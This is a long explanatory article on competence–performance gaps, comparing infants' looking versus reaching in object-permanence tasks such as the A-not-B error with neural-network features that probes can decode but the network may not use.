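# Competence without performance in infants, and decodable but unused features in neural networks

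## What are a competence–performance gap and an unused feature?

A competence–performance gap is a difference between what a person, animal or machine knows or can do in principle and what it does on a particular task. Developmental psychologists encountered this problem in infants. An infant may look longer than usual when a hidden toy turns up in the wrong place, as if it expected the toy elsewhere, yet reach to the wrong place when trying to find it. A similar puzzle arises in artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image classifiers and chatbots. If a network sorts photographs by kind of animal, a researcher may be able to work out which way each animal faces from the numbers inside the network, even though the network gives the same label to a dog facing left and a dog facing right. A property like this is an unused feature if the network's later computation never uses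 it.

In both puzzles, one measurement detects information and another finds no sign of it. Psychologists call it a dissociation when a subject succeeds on one measure of some knowledge and fails on another. A competence–performance gap is one explanation of this observation. A rival explanation is that the successful measure picked up something other than that knowledge.

### Competence and performance

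The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. Competence was a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance was their use of it, which is also affected by limited memory, distraction and slips. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of an English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" but still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, a listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses may know every rule the sentence follows but have run out of working memory. The same listener would also fail to understand Mandarin on hearing it for the first time, but because they don't know the language.

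Psychologists adopted the distinction to study creatures that cannot explain themselves. An infant who drops a toy may not know that unsupported objects fall, or may have poor control of its hand. To find out which, a researcher changes the task so that the suspected obstacle no longer matters. According to Firestone, researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language instead of speech so that the shape of its vocal tract would not determine whether it could learn a language. If the subject succeeds once the obstacle is gone, the obstacle probably caused the failure. If it still fails after several such changes, missing knowledge becomes the better explanation. Without such a test, anyone can protect a claim of competence from all evidence by blaming every failure on the task.

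Performance can also be better or worse than competence would suggest. A student may fail an exam out of anxiety despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing any of it. Millière and Rathkopf (2025) use these examples in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* to introduce definitions that avoid the word "knowledge", which some people would say machines cannot have. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour fits some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A program that looks up sums in a table of memorised answers is not competent at addition, however many it gets right, because it has no way to work out a sum outside the table.

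A system can fail a test because of what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary factors, which are influences on the result that are not part of the ability being tested. For example, a researcher can test the grammar of a language model (a network trained to predict text) by asking it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The question adds a demand, because judging sentences is a different skill from keeping track of their grammar. The phrase "under ideal conditions" leaves open how much help a test should give, since a hint or a worked example may remove an obstacle or may supply the ability that the test was meant to detect.

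### Reaching and looking

The psychologist Jean Piaget devised the A-not-B task to study object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. An experimenter hides a toy at one place, A, while an infant watches, and the infant reaches for it and finds it. After several repetitions, the experimenter hides the toy at a new place, B, again in full view. Infants between about 8 and 12 months often still reach to A, which is called the A-not-B error. Ramos, Pereira and Baptista (2026), in *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, compared 56 versions of the procedure. Most had two hiding places, and the most common rule was to switch to B after two correct searches in a row, but some experimenters let the infant search at once and others imposed a delay. In some versions, the experimenter scores where the infant looks instead of where it reaches. To reach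 correctly at B, an infant has to remember the new location, hold back a movement that has just worked and plan a different one, so an error could come from failing at any of these as well as from a poor grasp of object permanence.

The violation-of-expectation method tests what infants know without requiring them to search for anything. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace it to an objection against Piaget that infants who do not search for a hidden object may lack the motor skill rather than the knowledge. The experimenter shows the infant one event that fits the expectation under study and one that violates it, and times how long the infant looks at each. In an early design, from 1985, the infant first watches a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infant's looking declines. The experimenter then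 puts a box in the screen's path. In the expected event, the screen rises, hides the box and stops against it after 120 degrees. In the unexpected event, the screen swings through the full 180 degrees as though the box were gone. The infant has already seen the full swing many times, so a preference for novelty alone would lead to longer looking at the expected event. If infants look longer at the full swing, but not when the box is clear of the screen's path, they probably believed the hidden box was still there. Baillargeon helped originate the method, but she and her co-authors hold that researchers must consider other causes of longer looking each time, such as a preference for the familiar. Paulus (2022) argues that psychologists should give the method up.

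The method can reveal an infant's expectations, whether true or false. Margoni and colleagues point out that an infant with a mistaken rule about how objects behave should look longer at a possible event that breaks the rule. Looking is less demanding for an infant than reaching, which makes the method attractive, but it is still behaviour. If an infant looks longer because it knows where the toy is, that knowledge affects at least one behaviour. In a network, researchers can find information without measuring the network's behaviour at all.

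### Layers, activations and features

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in stages, or layers. The input, such as a photograph or a sentence, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer consists of many simple units. A typical unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer feed the next, and the last layer produces the output, such as a label or the next word of a text. Training sets the weights, which then usually stay fixed, while the activations differ from input to input. A layer's response to a photograph is therefore a list of activations, often hundreds or thousands long, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

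A feature is a property of the input that some pattern in the activations tracks. Researchers look for patterns across many units because a single unit often responds strongly to several unrelated things (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The simplest pattern is a direction, in which many activations shift together in fixed proportions when the property is present. Patterns can also take other shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week.

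Authors disagree about how much the word "feature" should imply. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, apply it to any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant to the presence or expression of its concept, so on their definition a feature cannot be unused. Only the broader definition allows unused features, because it leaves open whether a feature has a causal role.

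### What a probe is

To find out whether a layer's activations track a property, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input and predicts the property. Suppose the property is that the animal in the photograph faces left. The researcher runs the network on a large set of photographs with known answers, records the activations h₁, h₂, …, h_d at one layer, and fits a linear probe:

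p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the animal faces left. Each activation has its own weight w, and b is a constant. The logistic function σ turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1, with a sum of zero giving 0.5. With three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and b = −0.5, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and p is about 0.73. Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights and the constant until p matches the known answers as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on photographs not used in the fitting. Geometrically, the weights define a direction, and the weighted sum measures how far along it the activations lie.

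The probe is separate from the network. The researcher chooses the property, supplies the answers and trains the probe, without changing the network's weights or feeding the probe's result back into it. Probing therefore measures whether information is available, not whether the network makes causal use of it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as well established.

### Decodable, usable, used

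A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations better than suitable controls allow. Controls are needed because the probe itself learns. One control, proposed by Hewitt and Liang (2019), is to train a second probe on the same inputs with random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's success may come more from its ability to fit labels than from anything in the activations. It is harder to rule out that a probe relies on a correlated property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies mainly on which word is present, and gets the category right because particular words tend to belong to particular categories.

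Information is usable if it is in a form that later computation could draw on, whether or not it does. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the signals leaving the retina. These contain information about which object is in view, which matters to the animal, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple decoder could extract that information. Researchers often take success with a linear probe as a sign of usable form. The probe computes a weighted sum, as a unit in the next layer does, so a unit with the right weights could pick up the same information, but the probe's success doesn't show that any unit has those weights. Baker and colleagues add that information confined to one area, with no route to a second area, is not usable by processes in the second, whatever its form.

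A network uses information about a property if changing that information changes what the network goes on to compute, in a way that fits the property. If a researcher altered the activations that encode which way a dog is facing and every output became nonsense, the alteration might only have damaged the network. A network might also use the information even if it gives left-facing and right-facing dogs the same label, because it might rely on the direction to correct for viewpoint. Changing the information about direction while leaving the other activations alone would then cause the mistakes expected of a system that had the viewpoint wrong.

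### Three ways for information to go unused

When a probe decodes a property that doesn't affect the particular output a researcher is measuring, the probe's success is consistent with three different situations.

A network or an infant may use information for one output but not another. For example, a network might name the animal in a picture and also predict where the animal will be a second later, using the direction it faces only for the prediction. A researcher who checked only the names would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the direction at all. The infant who looks longer when the toy turns up in the wrong place, but then reaches to a wrong place, is another example if the looking reflects knowledge of the toy's location.

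A system may also contain information that nothing uses now but that something would use under other conditions. Baker and colleagues describe a rat searching a maze for food. The texture of the walls makes no difference to how the rat finds its way along the corridors, but it would matter if the rat began to look for a good place to climb out. For a language model, the other condition may be just a differently worded question. The boundary of this category is unclear because infants learn and researchers can train a network further. If the extra training builds the connection that lets the system use the information, one can argue that it is no longer the system the researcher first examined.

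Another possibility is that no later computation uses the information under any conditions. In the worked example above, suppose that the activation of 0.5 tracks the direction of facing, that no other activation does, and that every weight leading from it to the rest of the network is zero. The researcher's probe can still give that activation a large weight and read the direction from it, but changing the activation alters nothing later in the network. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing as one possible source of such information. This is by far the hardest of the three situations to establish, because the claim covers every output and every condition, and an experiment tests only a few of each. Even if the output stays the same after a researcher removes the information, the network may be using a second copy stored elsewhere.

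## What do infants show by looking that they do not show by reaching?

Psychologists first tested infants' knowledge of hidden objects by watching them search, and infants under about 9 months usually failed. When researchers instead timed how long infants looked, infants half that age seemed to succeed. Most of these results come from different tasks, with different delays and standards of success, so the contrast doesn't show by itself that infants use knowledge when looking that they can't use when reaching. A few experiments compare looking and reaching more directly, but their results conflict.

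### Failures of search

Piaget observed that infants younger than about 9 months do not search for a fully hidden object. If someone covers an attractive toy with a cloth, the infant does not try to lift the cloth and take the toy, although it can do both. Piaget concluded that for a young infant an object stops existing when it disappears (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985, *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*).

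Piaget knew of earlier behaviour that seemed to suggest infants understand that objects out of sight still exist. In the first month, an infant may look away from an object and back at it several seconds later. From about 4 months, infants who lose sight of a moving object look for it further along its path. Piaget thought they were only continuing or repeating an earlier action. He found search behind a cushion more persuasive, because an infant who fails to recover a ball one way tries others, such as lifting the cushion or groping behind it.

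Critics replied that lifting a cloth to grasp a toy takes two coordinated actions, and Piaget's own work had shown that infants only begin to combine actions this way at about 9 months. If so, an easier search task should reveal the knowledge at a younger age. Shinskey and Munakata (2003) cite several studies in which infants at about 5 to 7 months reached for objects hidden by darkness, before they reliably search behind covers. Baillargeon and colleagues doubted the early evidence of this kind because an infant who reaches in the dark may just be finishing a reach begun with the lights on. Coordination also can't explain all of the difficulty. Spelke and von Hofsten (2001) moved objects into infants' reach, sometimes behind a screen that hid part of the path. The infants reached much less often when the screen was there, even though it was too far away to block their hands.

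Infants who have learned to lift the cloth then make the A-not-B error, which Longo and Bertenthal (2006) count among the most consistently replicable findings in developmental psychology. Whether an infant makes it depends heavily on the delay between hiding and search. In a study published in 1985, the neuroscientist Adele Diamond tested infants every two weeks for months and varied this delay. According to *Abilities and neural mechanisms* (Diamond, 1988), delays of 2 to 5 seconds produced the error between 7½ and 9 months. Infants who erred at one delay stopped erring when Diamond shortened it by only 2 or 3 seconds, and erred again when she restored the longer delay. As they grew older, they erred only at increasingly long delays.

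In *Looking closely at infants*, Diamond reports that infants tested every two weeks for six months erred as consistently as infants of the same age who were new to the task. Performance on related tasks improves similarly with age. Sanders and Johnson (2021) describe a delayed-response study, in which infants had to respond to a location after a wait. The delay they could manage rose by about 2 seconds a month, from 2 seconds at 7½ months to 12 seconds at 12 months.

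The same infant can succeed at one delay and fail at another only two seconds longer, so a fair comparison of looking and reaching has to use the same delay for both.

### The rotating screen

In studies published from 1967 onwards, T. G. R. Bower reported signs of object permanence in infants as young as 2 months, but critics questioned his methods and offered other explanations. Baillargeon and colleagues designed the drawbridge-like screen described earlier to avoid these problems. They tested 21 infants with an average age of 5 months and 12 days. To make the screen seem to pass through the box, they built two compartments on either side of a one-way mirror, identical except that only one contained a box. They switched the lights to swap one compartment for the other while the raised screen hid the box. Adults who didn't know about the trick saw only a flicker. The box was out of sight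 for about 10 seconds of each 12-second cycle. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event than at the possible one.

The researchers used the control with the box clear of the screen's path to check for a simple preference for the larger swing, and its results supported their interpretation. In a follow-up, *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) noted that infants in that control might have stared at the box and ignored the screen. The follow-up therefore used a control without the box. Of 24 infants aged about 4½ months, half saw the events with the box and half without it. Those who saw the box looked longer at the full swing, while the others looked equally at both swings. At 3½ months, only the infants who habituated quickly, meaning that their looking fell off fast as they got used to the moving screen, looked longer at the impossible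 event.

The evidence is weaker for the youngest group, where only some of the infants showed the effect. Even at 4½ months, the control condition had just 12 infants, too few to rule out a mild preference for the screen's full swing. In 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues tested infants of about 5½ months without first habituating them to the screen, and found that they preferred the full swing even when no box stood in its path. They concluded that infants may look longer because they like to watch movement. Habituation is supposed to remove this preference by making the full swing boring, so the two sets of results need not conflict. But Baillargeon's inference depends on habituation having worked, and three of the 24 infants in her experiment never met the standard for habituation. The experimenters tested them anyway.

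If the infants did remember the box, the experiment would show that they kept track of an object they had seen seconds earlier in a repeated event. The experiment gave them only one place to remember, so it can't explain why older infants search in the wrong place when there are two.

### Remembering which of two places

Baillargeon and Graber (1988), in *Evidence of Location Memory in 8-Month-Old Infants in a Nonsearch AB Task*, tested memory for location directly. An 8-month-old saw an object standing on one of two placemats. The experimenter pushed a screen in front of each placemat, and 15 seconds later a hand reached behind one of the screens and retrieved the object. Infants looked longer when the hand retrieved it from behind the wrong screen. In 1989, Baillargeon, DeVos and Graber found similar results with 8-month-olds after delays of 30 and 70 seconds. In reaching tasks, infants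 of this age tend to search at A after 3 seconds and at random after 6. Baillargeon and Graber concluded that infants remember locations far better than their searching suggests, and that limited memory is a doubtful explanation of the A-not-B error.

Many authors cited the two papers as evidence that infants make the error when they reach but rarely when they look. Ten years later, Diamond pointed out in *Understanding the A-not-B Error* (1998) that neither paper had tested this. The error can only occur on B trials, after the hiding place has changed. Baillargeon's laboratory had never reported a B trial, so its results could be compared only with A trials, on which infants usually reach correctly too.

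Diamond accepted that a gap remained between the looking and reaching results. Infants of 9 or 10 months sometimes reach wrongly even on A trials after delays of 3 to 7 seconds, whereas the 8-month-olds in the looking experiments succeeded after delays of 70 seconds. But the two methods differ in more than whether infants respond by looking or reaching.

An infant has to recall where the toy is before seeing it again in order to reach correctly, but it can look longer at an odd outcome just by recognising that something is amiss once the outcome is in view. Diamond compares this with an experiment on newborns in which a tone signalled that glucose was coming. The newborns' heart rates didn't change in anticipation when the tone sounded, but they slowed on the rare trials when the glucose failed to arrive. The newborns seem to have registered that the glucose was missing, though they had shown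 no sign of predicting its arrival.

Researchers also judge the two measures by different standards: they expect every infant to reach correctly on A trials, but compare looking with chance. Suppose 40% of a group remember where the toy is and the other 60% guess between two places. Half the guessers will be right, so 70% of the group will reach correctly, and a researcher may report that infants of this age make errors. In a looking experiment, the same 40% could make the group's average looking time longer for the wrong location, and the researcher would report that infants of this age remember.

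Even tasks much more alike than these give very different estimates of infants' memory. Among the delayed-response studies that Sanders and Johnson review, one found that infants succeeded after a quarter of a second by 8 months and after 9 seconds by 12 months, while another found success after 10 to 20 seconds by 9 months. So the difference between a 70-second delay in one procedure and a 3-second delay in another doesn't measure how much better infants do by looking.

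Apart from the Baillargeon papers, the looking-time evidence about the switch to B comes mainly from Ahmed and Ruffman's *Why do infants make A not B errors in a search task* (1998). In four experiments, infants aged 8 to 12 months did both a search task and a looking task. In the looking task, the experimenter hid a toy at A, moved it to B, and after a delay brought it out from either A or B. Infants looked longer when it came out from A. This happened at delays where infants made the A-not-B error in the search task, and also after 15 seconds.

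This is much better evidence than an experiment with A trials alone. An infant who remembered only that the toy had been at A would not have been surprised to see it come out from A. On Piaget's account, the infant should have been more surprised to see it at B. The matched delays also remove the most obvious objection to comparing the two measures. Diamond's distinction between recall and recognition still applies, because the infants had to react to an outcome instead of predicting one. In the looking task, they also hadn't just reached successfully to A, so they had no such movement to hold back. The experiments make it likely that infants who search at A have some memory of the toy at B, but they don't show what keeps that memory from guiding their reach.

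### Eyes and hands on the same task

In versions of the task that score where the infant looks before the toy reappears, the infant has to recall the location, just as it does when it reaches. Looking and reaching then no longer differ in whether they require recall or only recognition.

*Response modality affects human infant delayed-response performance* (Hofstadter and Reznick, 1996) compared gaze and reach in a delayed-response task with 120 infants aged 7, 9 and 11 months. All three age groups did better than chance by either measure, but gaze was more often correct, and infants who reached were more likely to return to the old location after the correct one switched. When an infant looked one way and reached the other, the look was more likely to be right. This is some of the most direct evidence for a dissociation between looking and reaching, because both responses come from the same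 infant at almost the same moment. Infants also made the error when looking, however. In a second experiment, 12 infants aged 5 months looked towards the correct location more often than chance, but were more likely than the older infants to keep looking at the old location after a switch.

Bell and Adams (1999), in *Comparable performance on looking and reaching versions of the A-not-B task*, found no such advantage. They gave each 8-month-old both versions, and performance did not differ in either a first group of 62 infants or a second group of 47. Testing every infant both ways is a strong design because differences between infants can't be mistaken for differences between measures. But Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, point to a problem with the procedure. Bell and Adams switched the hiding place back and forth repeatedly,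 and their infants were right on only about 55% of the trials without a switch, compared with 80% to 90% in most standard versions. Infants guessing between two hiding places would be right 50% of the time. If the task was so hard that most infants were close to guessing by either measure, an advantage for looking would have been hard to detect. Hofstadter and Reznick also used repeated switches and did find a difference, so the procedure can't be the whole explanation.

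Other results don't settle the disagreement. In 2010, Kimberly Cuevas and Martha Ann Bell reported a study that tested the same infants monthly from 5 to 10 months. Through 8 months, infants did better by looking than by reaching, and at 9 and 10 months they did about equally well by either measure. This would mean the gap is temporary, but it conflicts with Bell and Adams's results at 8 months and with Hofstadter and Reznick's at the later ages. Dunn and Bremner also cite a series of experiments published in 1999 by Linda Smith and colleagues, in which infants generally looked where they reached. That is compatible with Hofstadter and Reznick's result if infants seldom look and reach in different places, and usually look in the correct place when they do. The dissociation would then be real but account for only a small share of infants' errors.

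Looking is not always the easier way for an infant to answer. A scoping review by Ramos and colleagues lists results from van de Weijer-Bergsma and colleagues, who tested infants at 7 and 10 months on both the looking and reaching versions of the task. Hardly any 7-month-olds passed the switch to B (1.4% by looking and 2.8% by reaching). At 10 months, 22.1% passed by looking and 45.6% by reaching. Infants may have cared more about getting the toy in their hands than about looking at the right place.

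The review also shows why it is risky to compare a looking score from one laboratory with a reaching score from another. Only 4 of the 56 procedures used both measures. Of the 11 that used looking alone, 4 had no delay and another 4 added one only after the infant had succeeded without it, whereas fixed delays were common in the reaching procedures. Even without a delay, infants did not always succeed by looking. In one such study, Bell divided 8-month-olds into two groups by score. The lower-scoring group looked at the correct place on 7% of the trials after a switch, and the higher-scoring group on 64%.

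Individual infants' scores are also rather unstable. In van de Weijer-Bergsma's study, reaching scores at 7 and 10 months correlated at only 0.226, so the earlier scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in the later ones. In another study in the review, which used looking, perseverative errors at 12 and 18 months had almost no correlation (0.04). Some of this instability may reflect uneven development, since infants change a lot in a few months. But if the scores are also noisy, one infant's success by looking and failure by reaching may be due to chance, and differences across a whole group are better evidence.

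### What do infants expect when they reach?

If an infant knows that the toy is at B but reaches to A out of habit, it shouldn't be surprised to find A empty. Dunn and Bremner tested this by recording how often infants looked at the experimenter after searching. Earlier work had suggested that infants look towards an adult more often when something violates their expectations, such as one object unexpectedly turning into another, but not merely because an object is new. Dunn and Bremner gave 48 nine-month-olds an A-not-B task with the experimenter looking straight ahead, towards A or towards B. The infants' looks suggested that they expected to find the toy wherever they had searched.

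This evidence counts against the idea that infants who reach to A know that the toy is at B. It is hard to reconcile with Ahmed and Ruffman's result unless an infant's expectation can depend on what it has been doing. An infant that has just reached to A several times may expect the toy there, while one that has only watched may not. However, this measure also has a weakness, because an infant may turn to an adult for help getting a toy it has failed to find, whether or not the empty hiding place surprised it.

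Dunn and Bremner cite the psychologist Marshall Haith and others, who raise similar doubts about looking time and argue that simple perceptual preferences can explain longer looking. This objection is stronger against the rotating screen, where the possible and impossible events involve different amounts of movement, than against the experiments with two hiding places. In those experiments, the same hand brings out the same toy and the correct side can vary between infants, so a preference for one side would cancel out across the group. A preference that depends on the order in which the infant saw the toy at the two places would be harder to rule out, which is one reason Ahmed and Ruffman's control tasks matter.

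### Two-year-olds who search in the wrong place

A gap between looking and searching also appears in children who are well past the A-not-B error. Infants in the rotating-screen experiments seemed to understand solidity, that one solid object can't pass through another. In 2000, Neil Berthier and colleagues tested whether toddlers could use this principle to find a ball that rolled down a ramp and behind a screen with four doors. A wall across the ramp stopped the ball behind one of the doors, and the top of the wall showed above the screen, so a child could work out which door to open. Three-year-olds reliably chose the right door, but children of 2 and 2½ did not. In the same year, Bruce Hood, Susan Carey and Sandeep Prasada dropped a ball behind a screen that hid a shelf, and found that two-year-olds failed to use the shelf to work out where the ball had stopped.

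Poor control of reaching can't easily explain these failures. Ramos and colleagues cite evidence that 18-month-olds can retrieve an object from one of four hiding places after a delay, with about 75% accuracy. But in that task the child sees where the object goes, whereas Berthier's toddlers had to infer this from the position of the wall and choose a door before seeing the result. The infants watching the rotating screen only had to notice that an event was impossible. The toddlers' failures are therefore a problem for the view that infants have a general understanding of solidity that they can apply to any task. They are less of a problem if infants can detect a violation of solidity but can't yet use the principle to predict where something will be.

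### How secure is the dissociation?

Infants look longer at events that would be impossible if a hidden object still existed, and they do so some months before they reliably search under covers. This age gap is the best-established difference, with evidence from more than one laboratory. For example, Wilcox, Nadel and Rosser (1996), in *Location memory in healthy preterm and full term infants*, used looking to find memory for a hidden object's location in very young infants. How to interpret the gap is less certain, because the looking tasks demand less and simple preferences may account for part of the effect.

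The claim that infants know the toy is at B while they reach to A has much less support. Ahmed and Ruffman's experiments are the best looking-time evidence for it, but Dunn and Bremner's results are evidence against it. An experiment could test whether repeatedly reaching to A erases infants' memory of the toy's new location or only changes where they reach. Infants would reach to A repeatedly, the toy would be moved to B, and the experimenter would measure how long they looked when someone else retrieved it from A or B. If they still looked longer at a retrieval from A, that would indicate that they remembered the toy was at B.

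Comparisons of gaze and reach are too inconsistent to support a general advantage for looking. Hofstadter and Reznick's result is a good reason to think that infants sometimes look at the correct location when they reach for the wrong one, but the size and even the direction of the difference vary with age and procedure. For toddlers, the evidence of failure to find the ball is clearer than the evidence of success that researchers contrast it with, because the latter comes from much younger children doing a different task.

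## Why do infants reach to the wrong place?

Younger infants don't search for a fully hidden toy at all, and older ones make the A-not-B error. An explanation of one failure may not explain the other. One explanation is that the infant knows where the toy is but lacks another skill needed to reach it. Other explanations are competition between memory and habit, or the behaviour of the adult who hides the toy. On the most radical explanation, there is no separate piece of knowledge behind the reach.

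### Can infants plan two steps?

Lifting a cloth to get the toy under it is a means–ends sequence. Diamond proposed in 1991 that infants can't organise such a sequence at 4 or 5 months but can at 7½ to 8 months, roughly when they begin to search under covers.

One test is to compare transparent covers with opaque ones. Five-month-olds can retrieve a toy from under a transparent cover, but perhaps without planning, because they may knock the cover off by accident when they grab at the toy they see. Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, therefore designed three experiments in which reaching straight for the toy didn't help. Twelve 7-month-olds took part in each.

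In the first experiment, the toy sat out of reach on the far end of a towel, and the infants learned to pull the towel to get it. The experimenter then put either a transparent or an opaque screen between the infant and the toy. Both screens required the same action, so if planning was the only obstacle, infants who had learned to pull should have done equally well with both. Infants also pull towels for fun, so half the trials had no toy. The score, called toy-guided retrieval, was the number of retrievals with a toy minus the number without one. With seven trials of each kind, the highest possible score was 7. The infants averaged 2.75 with the transparent screen and 0.67 with the opaque one.

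Baillargeon suggested that the infants might have taken the opaque screen for a solid wall that the toy couldn't pass through. They might also have needed to see the toy coming closer to keep pulling. In the second experiment, infants pushed a button, and one push dropped a ledge and sent the toy down a ramp and under the screen. The scores were 0.92 with the transparent screen and −0.17 with the opaque one, where infants pushed slightly more often when there was no toy. But these infants had learned to push the button for toys they could see, and might not have realised that it also worked for hidden ones. In the third experiment, infants learned to push the button with no toys present and with both kinds of screen, then watched a parent use it to bring down both visible and hidden toys. The scores were 1.75 with the transparent screen and 0.08 with the opaque one.

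The samples were small, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so give half the p-value of the more common two-tailed tests. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.06 and 0.07 for the first two results, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, and about 0.005 for the third. The third experiment is therefore the most convincing. Another 28 infants were not tested because they did not learn the action, so the results apply only to 7-month-olds who could learn it.

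Those infants could carry out a two-step action but didn't use it to get a toy they couldn't see. This counts against poor planning as the whole explanation, but the demands of the action could still contribute. In *Predictive Reaching for Occluded Objects by 6-Month-Old Infants* (2001), Spelke and von Hofsten suggest that a newly trained action may take up memory the infant needs to keep track of the toy. Alternatively, the infants may have remembered the toy but wanted it less once it was out of sight.

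### Reaching in the dark

Infants reach for objects in the dark at a younger age than they search under covers. Darkness hides a toy without putting anything in the infant's way, so this suggests that infants know about the hidden object and that the cover is the obstacle. The towel and button experiments suggest the opposite.

However, a cover does more than block the hand. Munakata and colleagues point out that an infant looking at a cover has visual evidence that no toy is there, whereas an infant in the dark has no visual evidence either way. The cover may also draw attention away from the toy.

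Spelke and von Hofsten's experiment with moving objects, from the last section, helps to separate these possibilities because their screen hid the toy without blocking the infant's hand, and they didn't train the infants. The toy moved diagonally down a board towards 6-month-olds. Just before it came within reach, it disappeared behind a small screen for about 0.5 seconds or a large one for about 0.9 seconds. Without a screen, infants moved a hand to where the toy was about to be on more than a third of the trials. With either screen, they did so on fewer than 5%, and 34 of the 47 infants tested with a screen never did. When the toy passed below the screen, they reached about as often as infants tested without a screen, so the screen didn't simply put them off reaching. They also kept following the toy with their heads, so they hadn't lost interest, and on straight paths they began to turn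 towards the far side of the screen before the toy came out.

These infants anticipated the toy with their heads but not with their hands, even though a direct reach would have been enough. The skill needed to remove a cover is therefore unlikely to be the only reason infants fail to search for hidden objects. But the toy moved quickly, and Spelke and von Hofsten allow that the infants may have needed more time to coordinate what they saw with what they remembered. Like Munakata and colleagues, they suspect that an infant's representation of a hidden object is good enough to guide looking but not reaching, and so that the limitation lies in the knowledge itself.

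### Memory and habit

Infants who make the A-not-B error can already lift covers, so difficulty planning that action can't explain the error. According to Diamond, an infant who succeeds at B has to remember where the toy was last hidden and inhibit the reach to A that was rewarded earlier. The memory fades within seconds, but the tendency to repeat a rewarded action lasts much longer. This explains why infants make more errors after a longer delay.

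Diamond sorts errors by whether the task strains memory, the ability to resist a habit, or both. A long delay can cause errors even at the first hiding place, A, where infants have no habit to resist. When the covers are transparent, infants don't have to remember where the toy is, yet some still reach to A when it is at B. Most errors happen when infants have to remember the location and resist the habit at once. When there are several hiding places in a row, infants who miss B tend to reach on the side nearer A. If they had only forgotten where the toy was, they should have missed on both sides.

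Errors made with the toy in view matter to Diamond's case because an infant who can see the toy can't have forgotten where it is. These errors are a problem only for theories that rely on memory alone, though Dunn and Bremner count them against Diamond's theory. Munakata and colleagues have a better objection, based on a 1985 experiment by Sophian and Yengo with a third place to search. Infants who could see the toy and still reached wrongly were as likely to reach to the third place as to A, so their errors may have been careless reaches rather than failures to resist a habit.

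Diamond also relies on experiments with rhesus monkeys. Monkeys with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex failed the A-not-B task under the same conditions as infants of 7½ to 9 months, and both succeeded when there was no delay. Monkeys with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, which are important for memory, could remember a location for up to 10 seconds. At 30 seconds they made errors, but no more often at B than at A. Poor memory alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the A-not-B pattern, at least in monkeys.

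The comparison with infants is less direct, because a brain that has lost a region may work differently from one in which that region is still developing. Diamond, in *Looking closely at infants' performance and experimental procedures in the A-not-B task*, adds that electrical activity over infants' prefrontal cortex changes during the months when they improve at the task, and that these changes correlate with their performance. But infants change in many other ways during the same months, so the correlation is weak evidence about the cause.

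Habit is the harder half of the theory to defend. If each rewarded reach to A strengthens the tendency to reach there again, more reaches should produce more errors. But infants are about as likely to make the error after one reach to A as after three. In a 1971 study, even 8 or 10 trials at A did not make the error more likely, although infants who made it kept making it for longer. Diamond acknowledges this problem. Two studies, one of them Diamond's, also found the error in infants who had only watched the experimenter retrieve the toy from A. These infants had no habit of reaching to A, so the theory needs some other tendency that infants can acquire by watching.

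### The dynamic field theory

In *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001), Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and their colleagues attribute the error to the processes involved in planning a reach. They reject the idea that it reveals anything about an infant's concept of objects. Smith (2005) suggests more generally that all knowledge may be inseparable from perceiving, remembering, attending and acting as they happen.

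Their dynamic field theory describes the plan for a reach as a field, a level of activation for every direction in which the infant could reach. The infant reaches in the direction where activation is highest. If u(x, t) is the activation for direction x at time t, a simplified form of the equation is:

τ · du(x, t)/dt = −u(x, t) + h + S_task(x) + S_cue(x, t) + S_mem(x, t) + I(x, t)

The constant τ sets how fast the field changes. Without input, the term −u makes activation decay to the resting level h. S_task is the input from the layout, such as two identical covers, and favours A and B equally. S_cue is the input from watching the toy go to A or B, and it soon fades. S_mem is the memory of past reaches, which builds up at A each time the infant reaches there. The last term, I, represents interactions within the field, where nearby directions strengthen each other and distant ones suppress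 each other, so that activation settles on one direction.

An example with invented numbers shows how the error happens. It leaves out the interactions and the resting level, and assumes the field settles quickly. The covers contribute 1 unit of activation at each place, and the memory of past reaches adds 1 at A, for a total of 2. Seeing the toy go to B adds 3 there at first, and this contribution halves every second. After one second the total at B is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the infant reaches correctly. After two seconds it is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the infant reaches to A. In the full theory, an older infant's field has a higher resting level, so the interactions can keep activation at B high after the cue has faded, and the infant can reach correctly after a longer delay.

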